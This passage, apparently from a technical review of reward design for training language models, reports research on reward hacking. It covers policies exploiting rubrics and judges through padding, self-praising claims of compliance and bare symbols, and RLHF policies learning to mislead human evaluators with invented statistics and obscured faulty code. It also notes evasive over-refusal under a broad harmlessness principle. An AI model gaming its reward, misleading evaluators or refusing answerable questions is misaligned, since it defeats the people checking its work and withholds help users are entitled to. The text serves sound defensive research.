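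$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. A rubric from a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents did not support any such probability, scored 36.

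Qin and colleagues compared eleven rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. The exploitation rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the rate ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude standard that simply rewarded decisive answers had a rate of 64% on these hard tasks, and seven of the eleven writers did worse.

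Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the hard tasks. This result is partly built into the test, because the certificates also defined what counted as a violation. But it still shows that the judge could apply the right standard once someone had written it down.

A general warning to the rubric writer wasn't enough. When the researchers added an instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence, the rates on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for three comparisons. The researchers didn't check whether the new rubrics rewarded refusing to answer questions that the documents settled.

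The exact exploitation rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks for violations. In one test, Qin and colleagues changed only that model, keeping 45 rubrics, the attacker's answers and the judge's scores fixed. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol. The main results relied on Opus 5, so their rates could well be too low.

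### One broad principle or many specific ones

If every list of criteria leaves something out, a developer might prefer to write one broad principle and let the model work out what it implies. Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023), which used the method from *Constitutional AI* to train preference models on different principles. For one, the feedback model used principles about five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. For another, the feedback model used nine versions of the idea that a reply should be good for humanity.

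The broad principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones on several of nine tests for the unwanted traits. It did worst on the test for insisting on having a personal identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer just under 60% of the time. This is understandable, since the trait has no obvious connection to the good of humanity. The preference model also detected ordinary harmful replies better than one trained on human labels.

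The broad principle was effective against the unwanted traits only at the largest of the five model sizes tested, 175 billion parameters. Current models are much more capable for their size, so that threshold is probably out of date, but a small judge may still apply a broad principle poorly.

The broad principle also left out helpfulness. When Kundu and colleagues trained a policy on it alone, the replies became evasive after about 250 steps, often beginning "I am not designed to". When asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the policy declined and recommended talking to friends or a counsellor, which was harmless but didn't answer the question. This policy was the safest of the three they compared on an automated harmfulness score, so the score would not have revealed the problem. Adding human comparisons for helpfulness to the preference model's training data prevented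 the evasiveness.

The main objection to broad principles is that the developer doesn't know how the model will interpret them. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation depends on the model's training data and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues that a general principle may cover more cases but be less transparent and predictable. With a rubric, the developer can at least see which criterion the output got credit for meeting.

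The evidence from training is mixed. Judges asked about overall quality detected padding that the medical rubrics rewarded. But in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on rubrics beat one trained on a judge's unaided rating, though on a benchmark that also grades by rubric. It seems sensible to use specific criteria for content and a broad comparison for everything else. Chen and colleagues' factuality reward combined them this way, and the broad comparison kept replies on topic.

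### Adding the missing criteria

The simplest repair is to add criteria for what a reply should avoid, with enough weight to affect the score. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this but didn't do so, and when Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the results didn't change. The developer also has to predict the faults. Penalizing each false claim separately would at least avoid the weakness in the vitamin D rubric, where only the first one counted.

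Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, instead add criteria during training, after the faults appear. For each prompt, they compare eight replies from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and writes criteria for them. It then removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to add before the next update.

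In one of their examples, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. A reply can earn full marks and then add an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid. The original rubric has no penalty for this, but comparing the reply with a more focused one could lead to a new criterion that penalizes it. The researchers also cite a finding that policies trained on rubrics learned to praise their own replies, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", and that this often fooled the judge, so a reply that announces its own merits is a realistic outcome of training.

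Their mathematical argument assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some written and some not. If g is the ideal update, ĝ the update from the written rubric and w the weights of the unwritten criteria, then

$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\sum_k |w_k|$$

Writing down a missing criterion reduces the sum, which tightens the limit on the error. The formula doesn't account for judge errors or for new criteria that are wrong.

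The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on a range of tests. However, its prompt for writing new criteria specifies positive weights only. A criterion can still address a fault by rewarding replies that avoid it, but the method could also keep adding things for replies to include.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the most important missing criteria are those that separate excellent replies from merely good ones. Their argument rests on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which favours high scores exponentially. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true quality of replies with score u, the average quality after training is

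$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

Errors near the top of the scale therefore cause most of the harm. The researchers calculate that ranking the best 10% of replies correctly is enough for nearly ideal results at moderate KL divergence, even if the scorer misjudges all the others. But this assumes that no bad reply gets a top score, and that assumption fails when a policy finds an exploit.

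They write such criteria by scoring a pool of strong replies with the current rubric, asking GPT-4.1 what distinguishes the top two, and repeating the process. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good replies | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
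| Refined with one pair of great replies | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four diverse pairs of great replies | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the gains partly reflect closer agreement with its preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that the rubric writer and the final judge would apply the same standards. The health model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from physicians, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351, so the gains don't only reflect GPT-4.1's preferences.

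### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the written criteria unchanged but ignore a random subset of them at each training step. They score all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. They do this to stop the policy from relying on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as a fixed template for "well-organized". On average, dropout doesn't change which replies get higher raw scores, but it adds noise, especially for replies whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

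GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. As a reference evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded replies to separate test prompts that had their own rubrics. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave for steps 400 to 600, late in training.

| Policy size | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
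| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the best score each policy reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. The largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

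The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing.

Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one criterion may leave a near-copy in place. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole, which raised the average reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain was for the 4B medical policy and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, dropping criteria separately scored 1.1 points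 higher than dropping them in groups.

The reference evaluation was itself a rubric score, so these results can't show whether dropout reduces faults that rubrics omit. The vitamin D example suggests dropout wouldn't reduce them much. The padded reply still wins in 33 of the 35 possible ways to drop three of the seven criteria, and it ties in the other two.

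## Choosing between written principles and human preference labels

A person comparing two replies can reject the padded one even if no written criterion mentions padding. This is the main argument for human preference labels, since the rubrics in the medical experiments failed largely because of what they left out. But the policy usually trains against a reward model that imitates the labels. Both the reward model and the people who supply the labels make mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit both kinds.

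### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison starts from the same policy and the same prompts and changes only the reward. It also puts both policies under equal optimisation pressure, which an equal number of training steps doesn't guarantee, because one reward can push a policy much further from its starting point than another. The evaluation has to be independent of both rewards. A benchmark that grades by rubric favours a policy trained on rubrics, and human raters may share the tastes of the people who supplied the preference labels.

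Of the two most direct comparisons, one compares AI labels with human labels and the other compares checklists with reward models. Both meet the first condition fairly well and the other two only in part. Equal optimisation pressure matters because which of two rewards is better can depend on how hard the policy optimises them.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality drops. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which they called the "gold" reward.

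Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold reward to zero at the start. The results fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, but in both, α governs how fast quality first improves and β how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

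These ratios have different practical consequences. If best-of-n peaked at 54 samples, where the usual formula gives a divergence of 3, its gain wouldn't vanish until about 440,000 samples, and few developers would draw that many. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, which is easy to reach by accident.

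The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Comparing two rewards at only one setting can also mislead, because the better reward may depend on the number of samples. Suppose two rewards have the invented best-of-n curves d(1.0 − 0.25d) and d(0.7 − 0.1d). At d = 1, or about 6 samples, the first curve is higher, at 0.75 to 0.60. The curves meet at about 150 samples, and at d = 3, or about 22,000 samples, the second is higher, at 1.20 to 0.75.

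Larger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its "true" reward was a model. The curves measure how well small models imitate a large one, and they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap as a second source of over-optimisation. It could make real quality peak earlier than the gold score does.

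Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, which learn directly from preference pairs. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's output, so this measure also came from a model.

### What more labels buy

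Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of labels. They treat training as a selection problem. If the quality of replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random replies beats the average by about σ√(2 log N). A policy with a divergence budget of K can choose among roughly e^K replies, but M comparisons provide information about at most 2M of them. The gain Δ therefore has two limits:

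$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The model is idealised because it assumes that a label gives no information about replies outside the comparison, whereas real reward models generalise.

Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. For the smallest model, the predicted √(log M) curve still explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while M itself explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by 3%. The researchers tested selection and reweighting of existing replies, not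 policy training, and no people took part.

Fresh labels may be worth more than extra ones. Gao and colleagues calculate what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model k times on outputs from the current policy:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

At the distance where a single reward model would peak, this multiplies the gain by 1 + log k, or about 2.4 for four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. The researchers didn't test these assumptions.

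### Three ways labels mislead a reward model

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace errors in learned rewards to mistakes in the labels, misleading correlations in the labelled data, and outputs unlike any the labellers saw.

They demonstrated the first cause with Sudoku, because a program can check whether a completed grid is valid. In a training set of a million grids, they labelled 500 invalid grids as valid and made these the only ones that ended in 7. The reward model judged 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled as valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

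The second cause can arise without any mistakes. Experts had marked the errors in a set of Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses happened to fall outside the marked errors. The reward model learned to score ellipses highly, and the trained policy put them in more than three quarters of its translations. Even with a KL penalty, BLEU fell from 23.1 to 21.0 at best. In another run, the favoured word was "conduct", and the policy wrote sentences about countries that "conduct the evidence" of a virus.

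For the third, the researchers trained a policy to summarise groups of articles, using a reward model that scored summaries for faithfulness. The shortest summary in the reward model's training data had seven tokens. More than 90% of the policy's summaries had two tokens or fewer, a length that no labeller had judged.

The same causes could affect labels about candour. If careful replies in the labelled data often ended with "more research is needed", a reward model could learn to reward that sentence in every reply, even on settled questions. A judge applying a written principle doesn't learn from the developer's labels, so it doesn't pick up coincidences in that dataset, though it still has any biases from its own training.

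### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

Reward models can also give their highest scores to gibberish. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find such text. The language model wrote a reply, and a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary then replaced each token with another, making the reply unreadable. The reward model scored the result, and GRPO used the score to update the language model. The attack needed no access to the reward model's internal calculations.

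The target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better reply. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.48. The gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second version of the attack, which decoded one model's token IDs with another model's vocabulary, averaged 33.64. Random tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model doesn't overrate all nonsense, and it took training to find the kind that scores highly.

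An ordinary policy probably wouldn't find this exploit, because the shuffle moved the search into gibberish from the first step and the researchers switched off the KL penalty, which would normally discourage such text. Still, the attack shows that ranking at the top of a benchmark of ordinary replies is little evidence of how a reward model will behave under an intensive search for high-scoring text. Similarly, judges that agreed with people still accepted a colon as a correct answer.

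### Convincing people of wrong answers

Better imitation of human labels can't help if the people themselves approve wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes this worse. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model that learned from human labels.)

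In one task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false-positive rates below cover questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

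| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but the policies became more persuasive. On the passages, they invented more plausible statistics and quotations than the untrained policy did, and stopped contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

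The last row isn't direct evidence about human labels, because its reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after watching how their evaluators worked, and its correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63). When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policy misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

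The evaluators had little time, and the policies had only 7 billion parameters. Longer checks might catch more errors, but a more capable policy might produce errors that are harder to spot. The same arguments could also mislead a language-model judge, so replacing people with one wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A narrow criterion would help with some of the tricks. For example, a program can check that every quotation appears in the passage, however persuasive the surrounding argument is.

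### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran the cleanest comparison of the two sources of labels. They trained one small policy from Google's PaLM 2 family in two ways, changing only the labels and keeping the same kind of reward model and the same reinforcement learning method. One set of labels came from existing human datasets and the other from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. People then judged the results.

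| Human judgement | Starting policy | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, effectively a tie. Any bias in human evaluation should favour the policy trained on human labels, so the tie is good evidence for AI labels. However, the comparison only roughly equalises optimisation pressure, because the two policies may have moved different distances from their starting point even with the same training method.

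A labeller's agreement with human labels was a poor guide to how well the trained policy performed. On summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people's choices 78.0% of the time, while a labeller the same size as the policy agreed 62.7% of the time. Yet people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the smaller labeller over those from the starting policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with PaLM 2 L.

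The small model did better still as a live judge. It rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers weighted every possible rating by its probability:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

This average can take any value between 1 and 10, so it avoids most of the ties that whole-number grades produce. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to summaries from training with the same labeller's reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the policy gets the labeller's scores directly and there is no reward model to go out of date as the policy changes.

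This comparison tests the effect of who applies the standard much more than the effect of written principles. With the shortest prompt, the labeller was essentially asked which reply was better. Adding detailed rating instructions raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and slightly lowered it on helpfulness. Most of the standard therefore came from what the labeller had already learned.

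Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues think other ways of combining them might. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer work that uses a small set of good human labels to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) more directly addresses the choice between written criteria and learned preferences. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests, after seeing replies of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The same model then rated each reply from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Small programs checked items such as required keywords. The researchers used the weighted scores to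 label one reply in each pair as better, then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on these pairs with DPO.

Other runs used the same policy, requests and DPO but took the preferences from Skywork or ArmoRM, two leading reward models, or from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether a reply meets explicit requirements. In the last two, a language model judges which of two replies is better overall, with corrections for style or length.

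| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

(The paper gives Skywork's IFEval average as 76.0, but its four component scores average 76.4.)

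The title overstates the results. Checklists came first on all three tests of explicit requirements, but Skywork came first on both tests of overall preference. Each reward did best on the evaluations most like it, as one would expect if neither is better in general. Checklists were more consistent, however, as the only reward source that improved on the starting policy in every column.

The result for the judge without a checklist is more informative because the same model did much worse without the written items, which rules out the judge's size as the explanation. The checking programs don't explain the difference either, since the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them, compared with 70.3 for the policy trained with the unaided judge.

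Two details weaken the comparison. The researchers trained only on the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences, and that 40% differed for each reward. The reward models' training data also mixed human preferences with preferences from language models, so the experiment isn't a pure test of human labels.

Both reward models beat checklists on most of RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark on which the reward model targeted with gibberish ranked first. The gap was widest on safety, where checklists scored 71.4 and Skywork scored 93.0. This is probably because each checklist was based on the user's request, so a checklist for a harmful request rewards fulfilling it. A fixed principle about harm wouldn't have this weakness. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training with AI labels produced a more harmless policy than training with human labels.

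### Image scores trained on human choices

For images, the usual alternative to plain CLIP is a scorer such as PickScore or HPSv2. Both fine-tune CLIP on people's choices between images for the same prompt, so that the chosen image gets the higher similarity to the prompt. This way they can learn preferences that captions rarely mention, such as a dislike of malformed hands. The score is still a similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding, so one image can probably still match many captions.

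Learning from human judgements doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, describe its two usual signs in images. Either the pictures visibly deteriorate, or they score lower under reward models not used in training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, report for several methods the second sign, which is easy to measure. They trained Stable Diffusion on an aesthetic score, which predicts how highly people would rate a picture's looks, then scored the results with ImageReward, which was trained on people's choices and whose scores also depend on the prompt.

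| Training method | Aesthetic score (reward) | ImageReward (check) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.40 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.27 |
| TDPO (reinforcement learning with a reward at each step) | 6.78 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT (gradients through the generator) | 7.22 | 0.19 |
| DAV (search, then imitation) | 8.04 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 |

Black and colleagues trained their image generator with DDPO, and TDPO comes from the 2024 paper on over-optimisation. With all three older methods, the reward rose while the check score fell. The DDPO and DRaFT figures come from the last version saved before the point at which the researchers judged that over-optimisation began, so stopping early hadn't prevented the fall. Results varied a lot between runs, particularly for DDPO, so the size of each fall is uncertain.

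The last two rows come from the researchers' own method, which searches for varied, high-scoring images and then trains the generator to imitate them. It raised the reward without doing worse on the check, so the choice of optimiser can matter as much as the choice of reward. Some of the fall in the other rows may also come from a gap in the specification, because the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. Applying these results to PickScore and HPSv2, which do depend on the prompt, is an inference.

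A developer would naturally use CLIP when a sentence specifies what the picture should contain, and a score trained on human choices when they want people to like the picture. Maximising either score is unsafe without a separate check.

### Cost, coverage and repair

Written criteria are cheaper to create than human labels, but applying them can take more compute. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, an AI judge requires many more calls than a trained reward model, and grading the checklist data took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Taking five ratings per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench were less consistent.

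Labels can capture preferences that nobody wrote down, such as a dislike of padding, coldness or misleading emphasis. But they cover only faults that appeared in the labelled outputs and that the labellers noticed. The two-token summaries did not appear in those outputs, and the labellers did not notice the invented statistics. Pang and colleagues also warn that an unrepresentative group of annotators can skew a reward, and suggest written principles as one possible correction.

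The clearest advantage of written criteria is that they are easier to fix. In early checklist runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly, without unnecessary material. Correcting a reward model trained on preference labels usually means collecting new labels on the policy's latest outputs and training the model again, and the developer can't be sure that this will produce the intended change.

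Anyone can inspect a written criterion, including a doctor or regulator who knows nothing about model training. A reward model gives a single number, which can be hard to explain. When a prompt asked for a sentence containing "dense", the Skywork reward model scored one correct sentence about a forest 33.1 and another 8.0, while the checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. However, readable criteria don't make the judge's reasoning transparent.

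The scorers can't be fully ranked because they were tested with different policies, prompts and evaluations. For a written principle about text, a capable judge with specific criteria is better than embedding similarity or entailment, which can both reward a policy for repeating or announcing the principle. The judge is also better than a reward model trained on preference labels when someone can state the requirement, as in "say when the evidence is uncertain", but labels are better when people can recognise a better reply without being able to say what makes it better. AI labels can replace human ones for many ordinary tasks if people still check for faults that the labelling model misses.

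## Auditing a reward before training

Before training, a developer can score outputs that ought to fail and see which ones the scorer accepts. The developer can then sample from the starting policy to see which of these outputs it already writes. Both checks are necessary because training reinforces an exploit only if the policy produces it and the scorer rewards it.

### Outputs that should fail

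The test set should contain several kinds of failure, including outputs that no sensible person would send. For the principle "The reply should say when the evidence is uncertain", it could include these:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Principle repeated | "The reply should say when the evidence is uncertain." |
| Principle negated | "The evidence is not uncertain: vitamin D tablets prevent colds." |
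| Near-empty text | A colon, or "Thought process:" |
| Claim of compliance | "This reply is candid about the evidence. Take vitamin D every day." |
| Padding | Four accurate paragraphs about vitamin D, then a flat promise that it prevents colds |
| Off-topic text | A hotel review |
| Misplaced doubt | "More research is needed", in answer to a settled question |

The developer pairs each kind of output that should fail with many prompts and computes a separate false-positive rate for each kind, because an average can hide a high rate for one of them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested math-verify, an open-source checker of mathematical answers, on 60 outputs that should have failed. The checker accepted 10 of them (17%), but those 10 were all the examples of one kind, which gave the right number without marking it as the final answer. That fault is mild, but a policy could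 have relied on the checker to miss it every time.

Wording also affects a judge's errors. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's false-positive rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for strings of the same kind. When a scorer accepts an output, variations of that output are therefore worth testing. Ray tested variations on deliberately flawed checkers, and after one round the checkers accepted every variant.

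The test set needs good outputs too, because a scorer that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. Another tool in Ray's tests, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad outputs, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. The developer should also report how many good outputs the scorer rejects and how many outputs it can't parse.

A small test set can't establish that a flaw is rare. If the scorer accepts none of n examples, its true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 6% for 50 examples and 0.6% for 500.

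### What the policy already writes

Lyu and colleagues had the starting policy generate 16 replies to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 replies in total, about 5% of the number in one of their training runs. They used simple rules to identify the replies that consisted mainly of a known exploit. If the reward were based on a written principle, people or a separate model would have to do some of this labelling, because padding and misplaced doubt have no fixed form.

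They then calculated each pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per training step at the start:

$$E = N \times p \times f$$

N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern, and f is the scorer's false-positive rate for the pattern. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with N = 256.

| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
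|---|---|---|---|
| Principle repeated | 0.01% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Claim of compliance | 0.5% | 90% | 1.15 |
| Padding | 5% | 40% | 5.12 |
| Off-topic text | 1% | 2% | 0.05 |

The judge accepts padding less than half as often as it accepts claims of compliance, but the policy pads ten times as often as it claims compliance. Padding is therefore rewarded more than four times as often, so the policy will probably exploit it first.

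If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true share is probably below 0.075%, so its exposure is at most 0.19. EleutherAI, a research group, proposes a way to measure rarer exploits. The method gives the policy the opening words of reasoning that leads toward the exploit, then measures how likely the policy was to write those words itself and how often the exploit follows. Multiplying the two gives the probability of reaching the exploit by that route. If the policy would write the opening once in 100,000 attempts and then exploit the scorer half the time, the probability is 1 in 200,000, which ordinary sampling would almost certainly miss. EleutherAI treats the accuracy of these estimates as something to test.

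The samples can also reveal failures that the developer didn't think of. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Reading the highest-scoring samples is probably the easiest way to begin.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a scorer by its accuracy on ordinary outputs, which rarely include a lone bracket or a reply that vouches for itself.

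In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, researchers fine-tuned a small judge to check mathematical answers, which raised its precision on a set of difficult cases from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against it, the reward diverged from the reference evaluation after about 450 steps, and training eventually collapsed. Training against the same judge without fine-tuning did not collapse. Fine-tuning had also made the judge accept bare claims of authority more often, 35.0% of the time instead of 21.7%.

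Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges on a smaller policy, using the same three starting points for each. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

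Accuracy is still useful as a minimum requirement. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Above that level, developers can't use accuracy to determine which judge is safe.

The overall false-positive rate can also mislead. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. They then halved the range so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the policies ended up worse, perhaps because the reward now consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

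### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. They used 14 patterns, including stray symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and claims that the answer was correct. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of these, so the researchers planted them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and its share changed across three versions of the policy. A pattern could therefore be common in one version and rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

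The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs used four of the judges, each on hard and easy problems from all three versions. Nine runs used the other three judges on hard problems only, and three control runs had no planted patterns. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 responses, with the judge as the only reward. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

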